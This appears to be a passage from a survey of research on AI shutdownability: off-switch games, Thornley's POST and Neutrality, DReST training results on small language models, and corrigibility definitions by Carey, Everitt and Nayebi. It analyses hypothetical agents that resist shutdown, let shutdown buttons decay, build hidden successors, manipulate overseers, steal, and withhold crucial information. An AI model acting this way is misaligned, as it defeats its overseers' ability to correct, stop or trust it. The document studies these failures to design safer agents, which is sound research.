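The human in the original game knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps a perfectly rational human and a robot that shares her payoff. In its main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

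| Payoff from running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human must decide from the version alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she allows it. The pair's average outcome is then 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only for modern code, which averages (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best they can do, so the assistant sometimes bypasses a rational human whose interests it shares, even with no error in its beliefs.

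Because the assistant acts independently, it still runs legacy code on version 2.0 and loses 1, which a fully informed human would have prevented. If the assistant could tell her the code type before she decided, she could choose correctly every time, and they would average 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed, or if its observations tell it nothing about the situation beyond what the human's observations already tell her.

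Between these extremes, changes that seem likely to increase deference can reduce it. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the best plan has the assistant run one type of code without asking. Their average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant defers less often. Garber and colleagues found that giving the assistant less information can also reduce deference, as can letting it send the human one more kind of message. In some games, that extra message changes the best plan from one where the assistant always waits to one where it almost never does.

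These results refine the theorem without contradicting it, and they identify a premise that the original game had built in without much comment. They also make that premise look unlikely to hold for capable systems, which may have more sensors than their overseers and process information much faster. (*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* takes up the partially observable game for its own design.)

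### Misleading signals and the choice of prior

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, examines the theorem's assumptions about how the robot reasons. The robot must value information, which some respectable decision theories don't always recommend. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may turn down free information because it might be misleading. An agent that uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones may also turn it down. Even an ordinary expected-utility maximiser can rationally refuse information if it isn't certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth thinks a sensible machine would have some doubt about this, because exact updating is computationally intractable and physical systems can malfunction.

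Neth's other objection applies even to a perfect reasoner. If a human's answers have any chance of being wrong, a sufficiently confident robot will stop deferring to them. Suppose a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always accurate, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, perhaps because Rob misheard or because she is deceiving herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

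Rob still values information in this example. It would lose nothing by hearing Alice's answer if it could then do as it liked. But at an error rate of 2%, it would book the hotel whatever she said. Deferring means giving up the option of ignoring her answer, and the theorem about the value of information gives no reason to do that.

The threshold of 1.2% depends on how Alice's errors are distributed. Neth assumes Alice is equally likely to err whether the hotel would be slightly disappointing or wonderful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, most errors fall in close cases, where they do little harm. With their formula and a moderate amount of noise (β = 5, where β = 0 is a perfectly rational human), Alice would err about 6% of the time, and asking would still be worth about 40.2. So Rob could tolerate a human who is often wrong about small things. This doesn't help if Rob suspects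 that people lie or deceive themselves about important matters, which is what worries Neth most.

Neth's most important point is that if signals can mislead, designers have to give the robot the right prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with. Otherwise, it may dismiss a frantic order to stop as a probable mistake. The off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to free designers from specifying exactly what people want, but Neth presumes that getting the prior right is just as hard. In an example borrowed from Russell, a robot has a plan to halt climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it is confident enough that people would approve, and doubtful enough about what they tell it, it goes ahead without asking.

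Russell answered a similar complaint by arguing that a method for finding an answer can be much easier to write than the answer itself. Someone who can't work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head may still be able to write an algorithm for it and prove the algorithm correct. This is a fair reply to the claim that learning preferences just moves the problem. But nobody has a comparable proof for a method of learning human preferences, and it isn't even clear how developers could install a chosen prior in today's neural networks.

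The complaint about unverifiable premises therefore applies fully to the off-switch game. To rely on the theorem, developers would need to know how often the robot *thinks* its overseers are wrong, what it considers possible, what else it can find out and what it knows that they don't. These conditions differ from obedience, but together they may be just as hard to secure. Obedience to a stop command could even be easier to check. Carey suggests a small, simple shutdown module that could override the rest of the system and whose code engineers could ideally verify. Even if its reward function and prior were wrong, the robot would need to have a slight incentive to keep the module and none to remove or ignore it. Uncertainty about human preferences can give a robot an incentive to keep a switch, as the worked example shows, but Carey's faulty robot loses that incentive in exactly the cases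 where people would need the module.

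## Agents with no preference about when they are shut down

Carey's shutdown module works only if the robot has no reason to remove it, even when the robot's goals are wrong. Thornley designed POST for that situation. In many of his examples, training has already failed and the agent cares only about paperclips. He asks what other property developers could have given this agent so that it would still let them switch it off.

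### Lives the agent does not rank

POST ("preferences only between same-length trajectories") requires an agent to have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and none between trajectories of different lengths. Preferences are defined here by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. For example, a paperclip maker that satisfies POST always takes two paperclips over one when shutdown comes after one step either way. It picks at random between one paperclip with shutdown after one step and a hundred paperclips with shutdown after ten.

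The lack of preference that POST requires is different from indifference. An agent that is exactly indifferent between a short life with one paperclip and a long life with three will choose the long life as soon as someone adds a fourth paperclip to it. Under POST, the agent still has no preference between the short life and the long one after that addition, although it prefers four paperclips to three when both lives are long. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. An agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences, and no single utility function can represent them, because any two numbers are either equal or ranked. The theorems that predict resistance commonly assume complete preferences. Because of the gaps, POST also doesn't require the fine balance that the indifferent agent in the toy theorem needed.

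Agents in the real world choose between *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to trajectories. Thornley therefore extends POST to say that the agent has preferences only between lotteries that make exactly the same trajectory lengths possible. He derives this from POST and three other conditions that he expects competent agents to meet, including that their preferences don't form a cycle.

Thornley argues that such an agent would not choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it, because both options nearly always make the same lengths of life possible. If resisting gives a 1% chance of shutdown after one step and allowing gives a 99% chance, both options still leave some chance of lasting only one step and some chance of lasting longer. A competent agent would not assign any length a probability of exactly zero, because it could then never raise that probability by updating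 on evidence, and might even accept a bet in which it lost everything if that length came up and gained nothing otherwise. In deployment, then, the agent should always be choosing between lotteries that POST allows it to rank. Its random choices happen in training, and they matter later only because of what they imply about how it chooses between those lotteries.

### From random choice to a refusal to pay

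The link is a condition called "If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts". Thornley illustrates it with an ice cream shop where a wheel decides which flavour you get, and you have no preference between the flavours. For a dollar, the server will bias the spin towards a flavour of your choice. You would presumably keep your dollar. You would also refuse if you had to pay only when one particular flavour came up, or if, instead of paying, you had to accept a blander version of one of the flavours.

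Applied to shutdown, the condition gives a property that Thornley calls *Neutrality*. Roughly, the agent never pays to shift probability between different trajectory lengths. More exactly, take two lotteries X and Y that make the same lengths possible. Suppose that the agent prefers X to Y given at least one of those lengths, and likes X at least as much as Y given each of them. Then it always chooses X. The proof has three steps:

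1. Split X and Y into parts, one for each possible length.
2. By POST's extension to lotteries, the agent has no preference between the parts of X, because they have different lengths.
3. Each part of Y is no better than the matching part of X, and at least one is worse. Choosing Y would therefore mean paying to shift probability between things the agent doesn't rank, so it chooses X.

In the paperclip example from the start, resisting shutdown uses up one paperclip and raises the chance of a second step from 10% to 90%. The totals for each length are:

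| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown after one step | 1 | 0 |
| Shutdown after two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser compares the options using the bottom row and resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares them within each of the other two rows, finds that allowing shutdown is one paperclip better in both, and allows it.

Row-by-row reasoning has a bad reputation in decision theory, and Thornley discusses a well-known case in which it fails. A shady character asks for $10 to protect your car while you are away. Whether you come back to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you would rather not have paid. It doesn't follow that you should refuse, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley replies that the case depends on your preferring paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a smashed one.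 A neutral agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards when it reasons row by row.

He also expects training to teach the agent not to spend resources on influencing when it is shut down. If an agent that fetches coffee picks at random between two identical cups, its user probably doesn't care which one it brings. Bribing the barista to hand over the right-hand cup would waste the user's money, so training would discourage it. This argument is less convincing for trajectory lengths, because the user may well prefer the agent to run for longer if it gets more done. Trainers who want POST have to make the agent choose at random *despite* such a difference. Later training for results might then reward the agent for spending resources to keep running. The claim that training would teach agents not to do this therefore needs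 separate evidence.

### The cost premise

To get from Neutrality to shutdownability, Thornley adds two conditions. *Maximality* covers choices between more than two options: the agent never picks an option if it prefers another available one, and it chooses at random among those that remain. The other condition, *Resisting Shutdown is Costly*, requires that for every available way of resisting, R, there is an available way of allowing shutdown, A, such that:

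1. "A and R are same-length lotteries".
2. For at least one length with positive probability, the agent "prefers A to R conditional on that trajectory-length".
3. For every length with positive probability, it "weakly prefers A to R conditional on that trajectory-length", meaning that it either prefers A or is indifferent.

The theorem is that an agent that satisfies Neutrality and Maximality never resists shutdown in any situation where this cost premise holds.

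This step matters to the objection that these theorems are empty, because its three clauses are the conditions of Neutrality with A in place of X and R in place of Y. For a neutral agent, the premise that resisting is costly amounts to saying that the agent has an option it would always choose over resisting. Maximality adds only that the other available options don't change this. The final inference is close to a substitution, and a critic could fairly say the theorem shows only that a neutral agent doesn't resist whenever resisting is something a neutral agent refuses to do.

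But the cost premise does not by itself imply that an agent allows shutdown. It is also true of the ordinary paperclip maximiser, which would prefer to have allowed shutdown whichever length came up. That agent faces the same cost, meets all three clauses and resists anyway, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Neutrality isn't enough by itself either, since a neutral agent will block its button if doing so costs nothing and helps it make paperclips:

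| | Resisting costs a paperclip | Blocking the button makes work easier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximiser | Resists | Blocks the button |
| Neutral agent | Allows shutdown | Blocks the button |

The theorem therefore shows a difference between the two agents that doesn't come from a dislike of resisting, since neither POST nor the ice cream condition mentions buttons or overseers. The critic is right that the last step of the proof adds little. The result depends mostly on two other claims. The first, made earlier, is that an agent trained to choose at random between lengths will refuse to give anything up to change them. The second, made outside the proof, is that resisting nearly always requires giving something up.

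Thornley supports the latter claim by pointing out that resisting takes time, energy and computing power, which the agent could almost always have spent on what it values. This is plausible, but the third clause requires allowing shutdown to be at least as good as resisting for *every* length that the agent thinks possible, not just on average, and a competent agent rules out no length. If guarding the button would teach the agent something that became useful only after a thousand steps, the clause would fail, even if the agent thought it had almost no chance of running that long.

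### Where the cost premise fails

The simplest exception is a paperclip maker that builds its factory over the only shutdown button. No other site would yield more paperclips, so the premise that resisting shutdown means making fewer paperclips is false in this case. Thornley's answer is again to install several means of shutdown.

A decaying button is also an exception, and having several buttons helps less if the agent neglects them all. Suppose that maintaining the button uses up one paperclip and raises the chance of shutdown after one step from 10% to 90%. If the agent neglects the button, it ends up with 1 paperclip if it runs for one step and 3 if it runs for two. If it maintains the button, it ends up with 0 or 2. Neglect yields one more paperclip for each length, so the neutral agent lets the button decay, because it won't give up paperclips to make an earlier shutdown more likely,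 just as it won't give them up to make a later one more likely.

A neutral agent doesn't act as if nobody will ever shut it down, which Thornley counts as an advantage over Armstrong's and Holtman's designs. It gives weight to the lives in which shutdown comes early, so developers could train it to care about stopping in an orderly way. They could also train it to value maintenance for its own sake in lives of every length, since POST allows almost any preferences between lives of the same length. But they would have to add that value separately, much as Holtman had to add a penalty.

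#### Survival as evidence of power

Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt suggested a subtler kind of exception to Thornley. An agent might reason that if it resists and is still running afterwards, it must be powerful, and could therefore make many more paperclips. In his example, a two-step life after resisting is now worth 10 paperclips instead of 2:

| | Allow | Resist with many resources | Resist with few resources |
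|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown after one step | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shutdown after two steps | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| Chance of reaching a second step | 10% | 90% | 10.01% |

Of the first two options, allowing shutdown is better for a one-step life and resisting is better for a two-step life, so Neutrality doesn't determine which the agent chooses. In Thornley's full proposal, the agent adds up its scores for all the lengths of life without weighting them by probability, a condition he calls *Neutrality+*. If a paperclip counts equally in lives of either length, allowing totals 4 and resisting totals 10, so the agent resists.

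The right-hand column gives his main answer. Surviving after hardly resisting would be even better evidence of power, so hardly resisting is worth 11 if the agent lives for two steps. Neutrality makes the agent prefer this option to resisting with many resources. The agent therefore still resists, but so feebly that its chance of reaching a second step is only a hundredth of a percentage point higher than if it allowed shutdown.

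This answer depends on low-effort resistance being ineffective. That would be true for an agent that had to fight past guards, but a software agent might be able to disable a badly protected shutdown script with a single command. A neutral agent looking for the easiest way to resist has no reason to avoid one that works.

Thornley gives other reasons for optimism. An agent that did not resist shutdown and was left running would learn that people were willing to let it pursue its goals, which he expects to be better news than learning that it is powerful. Both kinds of news matter less as the agent becomes surer of its own abilities and of how people behave, while the drawback of resisting remains.

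Developers can also give agents more reason not to resist, for example by pledging to stop trading with agents they catch resisting, or by training agents to dislike resisting. This dislike can be much weaker than the aversion that would have to be stipulated for an ordinary maximiser. If resisting in the original example used up no paperclips, it would yield 2.8 paperclips on average, against 1.2 for allowing shutdown, so an ordinary maximiser would need an aversion worth more than 1.6 paperclips to leave the button alone. For the neutral agent, any aversion above zero would be enough. Thornley says that even a "weak and patchy" aversion would make the premise true in more situations.

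#### A hidden successor

An agent can also build another agent to carry on its work. Thornley replies that the easiest way for it to do so is to copy itself, and an exact copy would also be neutral. To make a capable successor that wasn't neutral, the agent would probably have to set up a training process, and it would face its own problem of getting the successor to do what it wants. People could watch for this more easily than for every possible form of resistance. He also argues that neutral agents will usually act openly, because they choose the route that uses the fewest resources and won't spend extra on secrecy to keep themselves running longer.

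Secrecy can also serve another purpose. Suppose the agent values the paperclips its successor will make after the agent is shut down. Building the successor openly uses up 1 paperclip, and overseers find and stop it 90% of the time. Building and hiding it uses up 2 paperclips in total, but overseers then find and stop it only 10% of the time. A successor that isn't stopped makes 10 paperclips.

NO SUCCESSOR: 0

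OPEN SUCCESSOR: 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0

HIDDEN SUCCESSOR: 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7

The gain of 7 is the same however long the original agent runs, so Neutrality requires the agent to build the hidden successor. The agent will then let people shut it down while the successor continues its work. If the successor is a copy, it would also shut down when told to, but the overseers can't tell it to if they don't know it exists. The problem would not arise if the agent cared only about what happens before its own shutdown. Thornley's examples count paperclips only up to that point, but POST doesn't guarantee that a trained agent's preferences will be limited in the same way.

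### Training agents to choose at random

Armstrong and Holtman specified utility functions without saying how to instil them. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, proposed a training method for POST. They called it DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". An agent goes through a series of runs in environments that look identical to it, and cannot observe or remember which lengths it chose before. In run number *i*, collecting a coin of value *c* earns:

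λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *a* is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. Dividing by *m* means that collecting the maximum in a short run earns as much as collecting the maximum in a long one, and the power of λ reduces the reward for repeating a length.

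With λ = 0.9, two lengths and two runs, a perfect first run earns 1. A perfect second run earns about 0.95 if the agent repeats the first length and 1.05 if it switches. An agent that can't remember its first choice does best by choosing each length with equal probability in every run. Thornley and colleagues proved that in any series of two or more runs, the policy with the highest expected reward chooses as randomly as possible between lengths and collects as much as possible within each. They tested this on simple agents in a single grid world, using a basic policy-gradient method and a table instead of a neural network.

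Cullen and colleagues extended the experiment to neural networks. They built grids of up to five by five squares in which stepping on a button delays shutdown. They trained agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, none of which was a rotation or reflection of a training grid. Training ran for 100 million steps with PPO and A2C, two policy-gradient methods of the kind that Orseau and Armstrong's theorem does not cover.

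Cullen and colleagues scored randomness from 0, for an agent that always picks the same length, to 1, for an even split between two lengths. On the test grids, agents with an ordinary reward scored 0, while the DReST agents scored 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C. A score of 0.75 is equivalent to picking one of two lengths about 79% of the time, which is well short of an even split. They think a rough approximation is good enough, since the argument for Neutrality requires only that the agent's choice be random to a significant degree.

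The DReST agents also scored higher on Usefulness, which compares an agent's result with the best possible result for the length it chose. They scored 0.74 with both methods, while the ordinary agents scored 0.67 and 0.64. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, and Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice helped prevent the DReST agents from overfitting.

#### Does random choice lead to Neutrality?

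Cullen and colleagues' experiments with language models are a more informative test of the theory. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. In one prompt, the model must write a policy memo. It can keep the default shutdown time and write a memo scoring 7 or 6, or request extra time and write one scoring 10 or 8. DReST rewards the model for choosing at random between the 7 and the 10 while avoiding the 6 and the 8.

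They then gave the models 500 prompts of a kind that they had not trained on. In one example, a model is drafting a speech for a mayor and can spend time on changing the probability of an early shutdown:

| | Leave the probabilities alone | Pay to change them |
|---|---|---|
| Early shutdown | 60% chance, score 4 | 30% chance, score 3 |
| Late shutdown | 40% chance, score 9 | 70% chance, score 8 |
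| Expected score | 6.0 | 6.5 |

This has the same structure as the paperclip example. Paying raises the expected score but lowers the score by one point for each length, so an ordinary maximiser would pay and a neutral agent would not. The DReST training had involved no gambles of this kind. The results, averaged over five training runs for the trained models, were:

| Model | Chance of choosing the longer life | Average chance of paying to change shutdown | Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice |
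|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before DReST | 99.5% | 62.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen after DReST | 48.7% | 29.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama before DReST | 78.9% | 41.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama after DReST | 50.2% | 22.7% | 0% |

Cullen and colleagues read this as support for the prediction that POST leads to Neutrality. The drop is evidence for it and isn't just a general increase in randomness, because Qwen's average chance of paying fell past 50% and Llama's moved further below it. But Neutrality requires the agent to *always* refuse to pay, and Qwen still had a 30% chance of paying. By the behavioural definition, a model that chooses at random between paying and not paying has no preference between them. A model with a 29.7% chance of paying at each of ten independent opportunities would pay at least once about 97% of the time. The last column of the table looks much better, but it describes a model that always takes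 its most likely option.

Three sets of control prompts help explain what the models learned. Qwen favoured changing the shutdown probabilities when this improved the score for each length, was close to indifferent when it made no difference, and weakly opposed it when it lowered the score. Neutrality predicts roughly this pattern. Llama was reluctant to change the probabilities even when this would have improved the score for each length, so it may have learned something closer to a general aversion to influencing shutdown. That may be just as good for safety, but it makes Llama's result weaker evidence for the mechanism the proof describes.

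In an earlier version of the experiments, Cullen and colleagues gave a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, prompts in which it could explicitly influence a human overseer to get a longer run. Training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%. That is a large improvement, but a model that still tries to influence its overseer almost half the time should not be called shutdownable.

These language models were all small, and they answered multiple-choice questions about shutdown instead of acting in an environment where they could be shut down. Cullen and colleagues plan tests with agents that use computers. They also acknowledge that making an agent reliably satisfy POST might be as hard as giving it the right goals, which would make POST a poor failsafe. They have not yet compared how well POST and other conditions carry over to new situations.

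### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that designs made to solve the shutdown problem impose a "high safety tax" on performance. In one of the training grids, for example, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before the default shutdown, or press the button and collect one worth 4. An agent that satisfies POST perfectly presses the button half the time and averages 3, while an ordinary agent always presses it and gets 4. The small "training tax" that Cullen and colleagues report refers to the few extra training steps DReST needs, not to this loss of performance.

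Thornley replies that competent agents in deployment will instead be choosing between lotteries that make the same lengths of life possible, and there they can have definite preferences and plan ahead. Suppose an agent manages a user's money and can either add $1 now or invest, which adds nothing now and $3 at the next step if the agent is still running. Taking the dollar earns more if the agent runs for one step ($1 rather than $0), and investing earns more if it runs for two ($3 rather than $1). Neutrality doesn't determine which option the agent chooses, so Thornley derives Neutrality+ to deal with such cases.

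The derivation requires a common scale for lives of different lengths. Trainers set one by making the agent indifferent between certain even gambles. For example, it might be indifferent between a 50% chance of an extra dollar in a short life and a 50% chance of an extra dollar in a long one. Write (0, 3) for an option that scores 0 in a short life and 3 in a long one. The proof that the agent invests then goes like this:

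1. The agent prefers (0, 3) to an even gamble with scores of (0, 2.5), by Neutrality.
2. It is indifferent between that gamble and another with scores of (1.25, 1.25), because on the common scale this only moves 1.25 from the long life to the short one.
3. It prefers (1.25, 1.25) to taking the dollar, (1, 1), by Neutrality again.
4. So it prefers investing to taking the dollar, because its preferences are transitive.

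In general, the agent chooses the option with the highest total across lengths, so here it chooses the option that totals 3 over the one that totals 2. It acts like an ordinary maximiser that is certain it can't change when it will be shut down, even though it may know that it can. Thornley compares this to how you might live if you were sure that nothing you did could affect your chance of dying at any moment. You would still save money, as long as you thought you would probably live to spend it.

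A neutral agent can also protect itself from damage. "Length" means the time until the agent receives a shutdown signal, so a crash does not count as a shutdown. In one example, a rubbish-collecting robot has to cross a busy road. If it crosses now, it has a 50% chance of scoring 4 before shutdown and a 50% chance that a car destroys it and it scores 0. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it is certain to score 3. It waits because 3 is more than the average of 2 it would get by crossing now.

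#### Work or steal

These answers leave a problem when the agent's conduct affects how long people let it run. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent cares only about its user's bank balance. It can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and if it is still running at the next step, it will earn another $100.

| | Work | Steal |
|---|---|---|
| Early shutdown | 1% chance, $1 | 99% chance, $2 |
| Later shutdown | 99% chance, $101 | 1% chance, $102 |
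| Expected balance | $100 | $3 |

A neutral agent steals, because this brings one dollar more for each length. It gives up $97 on average, and it does so although the user would have wanted it to work. The example also shows that the threat of shutdown can't deter a neutral agent from bad behaviour. Overseers lose an incentive that would have kept an ordinary maximiser honest here, although the same incentive might lead that maximiser to hide a theft. (Neutral agents can also manage the news, like the agent that built an arm to press its own button.)

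Thornley accepts that this is a drawback but replies that any agent whose goals aren't fully aligned with ours will sometimes do things we dislike, and that this one at least lets us shut it down afterwards. Its developers can then retrain it to care about obeying the law. If retraining lowers the value of the stolen money from 2 to 0, working becomes better than stealing for each length, so the agent works. Developers would need to get POST right on the first attempt, but could correct the agent's other preferences as problems appeared.

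This is a good reply when the harm is a small theft that somebody notices, but it is much weaker when the harm is irreversible or takes a long time to discover. Retraining also fixes only the kind of bad behaviour that prompted it. An agent that has learned not to steal will still ignore the effect on its own shutdown when it decides whether to do something else its user would hate.

The size of the tax in practice is unknown. Thornley expects neutral agents to be useful if people keep the chance of early shutdown small. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this by measuring how much neutral agents achieve in total, without adjusting for the length of life they chose. Thorstad thinks developers can't judge whether the tax is worth accepting until they know how likely agents are to resist shutdown.

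## Results that write obedience into the agent

Thornley has to derive shutdown from random choice. Other researchers put obedience into the definition of a good policy or into the agent's objective. Their theorems look most like the *blocking ranked last* version of the toy theorem, in which the author assumes what the proof is supposed to show.

### Obedience without vigilance

In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt model shutdown as a sequence of events. The agent acts, the human asks it to stop or carry on, the agent responds, and the system either shuts down or doesn't. The response and the shutdown are separate events, so the model can include an agent that tries to obey but has already built subagents that won't stop. Their running example is a chatbot that tries to keep people talking for as long as possible. It can manipulate a user before she decides whether to leave and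 open a new chat window after she has asked it to stop.

They call a policy *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience.* If the human asks for shutdown, the system and all its subagents shut down with probability 1. This must hold even in situations where she would never actually ask.
- *Vigilance.* The human asks for shutdown whenever she would be better off with the system off, judging by the information she has. The agent has to behave in a way that keeps her vigilant.
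- *Caution.* Shutting the system down leaves the human with an expected utility of at least 0, which stands for a neutral outcome. This excludes an agent that makes itself so indispensable that nobody can afford to switch it off.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable policy gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. Whenever she would be better off with the system off, she asks it to stop and it does. In all other cases, carrying on is at least as good for her as stopping. Her expected utility is therefore at least as high as if the system always shut down, and the caution condition requires that shutdown utility to be at least 0.

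The short proof shows how little obedience achieves by itself. Suppose that talking to the chatbot is worth 1 to half its users and −3 to the other half, and that leaving is worth 0. If the chatbot lets people make up their own minds, the second group leaves and the average is 0.5. If it charms everybody into staying, the average is −1. Nobody asks the charming chatbot to shut down, so this can happen even if it is perfectly obedient and would shut down at once when asked.

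Aran Nayebi makes a similar point in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. An overseer approves everything, the agent's action is worth −2 to her, and shutdown is worth −1. An agent that meets Nayebi's criteria for corrigibility asks permission, receives it and produces −2. Another agent disables its switch without asking and does some good. Nayebi concludes that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. (Caution fails in the first case as well as vigilance, since even a watchful overseer could have got no more than −1.)

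### Why obedience matters to people who might change their minds

Carey and Everitt's main theorem concerns *non-obstruction*, an idea of Alex Turner's. An agent is non-obstructive across a range of values that a human might have had if, whichever of those values she had, she would do at least as well with the agent running as with it shut down. Turner suggested that non-obstruction was the underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems, and Michael Dennis suggested in reply that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it.

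Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the human's values and behaviour that leaves her vigilance intact. The forward direction repeats the argument above. The converse is less obvious, because it derives obedience from a condition on how well people do. They prove it by taking any lapse in obedience or vigilance and constructing a change in values that makes the lapse as harmful as you like.

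A cleverer chatbot might manipulate the user, work out what she really values, and then do the opposite of what she tells it. It would shut down whenever shutdown was better for her, so it would serve her well by her present values. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, it would give her an average utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. A chatbot that followed her instructions without manipulating her would adapt to the change. So the theorem goes beyond restating the definition by giving a reason to want obedience even from an agent that already knows what people want.

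*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes shutdown instructability as a stronger and more nuanced definition of not resisting shutdown than its own. But shutdown instructability still permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer but also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. The human is better off on balance, so a vigilant human need not stop the agent.

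### An algorithm that assumes its result

Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that picks the highest-reward policy among those that are obedient, cautious and keep the human vigilant. They prove that the algorithm outputs a shutdown instructable policy if one exists, which they call "immediate" from the definition. Premise 4 of the charge is true of this result, since the theorem assumes that the agent doesn't resist.

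They acknowledge that vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function, and that designers who had that function would have much less need for a corrigible agent. Nayebi also says that needing an explicit human utility function limits practical use.

The definition is more useful for comparing designs that were not built around it. Carey and Everitt apply it to utility indifference and to a later variant called *causal indifference*. A causally indifferent agent adds up how well it would do if somebody made the human say "carry on" and how well it would do if somebody made her say "stop", ignoring its own influence over which she says. In the earlier example, maintaining a button lowered the value of an agent's work from 10 to 9, and the utility-indifferent agent let the button decay. If failing to stop carries a penalty *k*, the causally indifferent agent compares:

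MAINTAIN: 9 + 0 = 9

LET IT DECAY: 10 − *k*

The agent maintains the button for any *k* above 1. Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference can give full shutdown instructability, while utility indifference gives only a weaker form, and that causal indifference needs milder assumptions about whether the agent can still obey later. Both proofs also assume that an indifferent agent will keep the human vigilant, which neither design guarantees. Comparing these designs, which people had proposed for other reasons, with the definition of shutdown instructability reveals this missing step.

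### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi replaces the agent's single objective with five scores, from the most important to the least:

1. *Deference*: +1 for waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without it or for switching itself off.
2. *Switch access*: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. *Truthfulness*: +1 if everything the agent says is true, and −1 otherwise.
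4. *Low impact*: a penalty for changing how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals, which discourages irreversible actions.
5. *Task reward*: ordinary usefulness, which must lie between −B and B.

The agent multiplies each score by a weight and maximises the total. The weights must be far enough apart that a score with a smaller weight can never outweigh one with a larger weight.

A version with only deference and a task shows how large that gap is. Suppose task rewards range from −10 to 10 and the task has a weight of 1. In the worst case for deference, acting without approval earns 10 and waiting earns −10. The table gives the totals for two deference weights.

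| Deference weight | Wait | Act without approval | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 − 10 = −1 | −9 + 10 = 1 | Acts |
| 11 | 11 − 10 = 1 | −11 + 10 = −1 | Waits |

The weight must be more than 10, the largest task reward. With all five scores, the deference weight must exceed the sum of the truthfulness weight, half the low-impact weight, and B times the task weight. If the low-impact score's mildest penalty is 0.01 and task rewards lie between −1 and 1, its weight must be more than 200 times the task weight.

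Nayebi's single-round theorem applies to the partially observable off-switch game, extended so that the agent can send messages. Under the theorem, an agent with suitable weights always waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells the truth and minimises its impact. It maximises its task reward only within those limits. The proof takes any policy that sometimes acts without approval and shows that replacing each such action with waiting increases total utility.

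This proof holds however likely the human is to be right and whatever she can see. Nayebi presents this as a strength, and in one way it is, because the assistant that did best by running some file-deletion code without asking would always ask if it had these weights. But the proof of the *blocking ranked last* theorem didn't depend on such details either, because both proofs start from a model in which deference is worth more than anything else.

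#### A comparison that doesn't quite work

Nayebi's impossibility result for agents with a single stream of rewards is a weaker answer to this complaint than it first appears. The five-score agent is meant to succeed where those agents fail, but its weighted total is also a single number in each round, and it maximises the discounted sum of those numbers. It avoids the impossibility result because the positive theorems leave out the REWIRE action, so the two results don't put the agents in the same environment.

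The game leaves out ignoring the human's answer, which is another way to resist. If the agent asks for approval and the human says no, the rules shut the agent down. Carey and Everitt's model lets the agent ignore the answer.

#### What the other scores miss

In Nayebi's design, an agent that says nothing gets the maximum score for truthfulness. Suppose the agent's task reward favours running some code, and the human would refuse if she knew that the code deletes her backups. The agent can ask for approval without mentioning the backups. Nayebi recognises that truthful messages can omit crucial information and relies on the low-impact score to deal with this, but that works only if the score covers the harm. Because the agent can omit such information, Nayebi's proof that the design benefits people has to assume a vigilant overseer, whereas a shutdown instructable agent must keep her vigilant.

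The February 2026 workshop version of Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* changes how the agent measures its effect on its off switch. Suppose the switch has a 50% chance of failing by the next round unless the agent services it. The 2025 version compares the switch's future condition with its present one, so neglect incurs a penalty of 0.5 and servicing incurs none. The later version compares the future condition with what it would be if the agent did nothing. Neglect then incurs no penalty, but servicing incurs a penalty of 0.5 because it makes the switch more likely to work, so the agent has a reason to let the switch decay.

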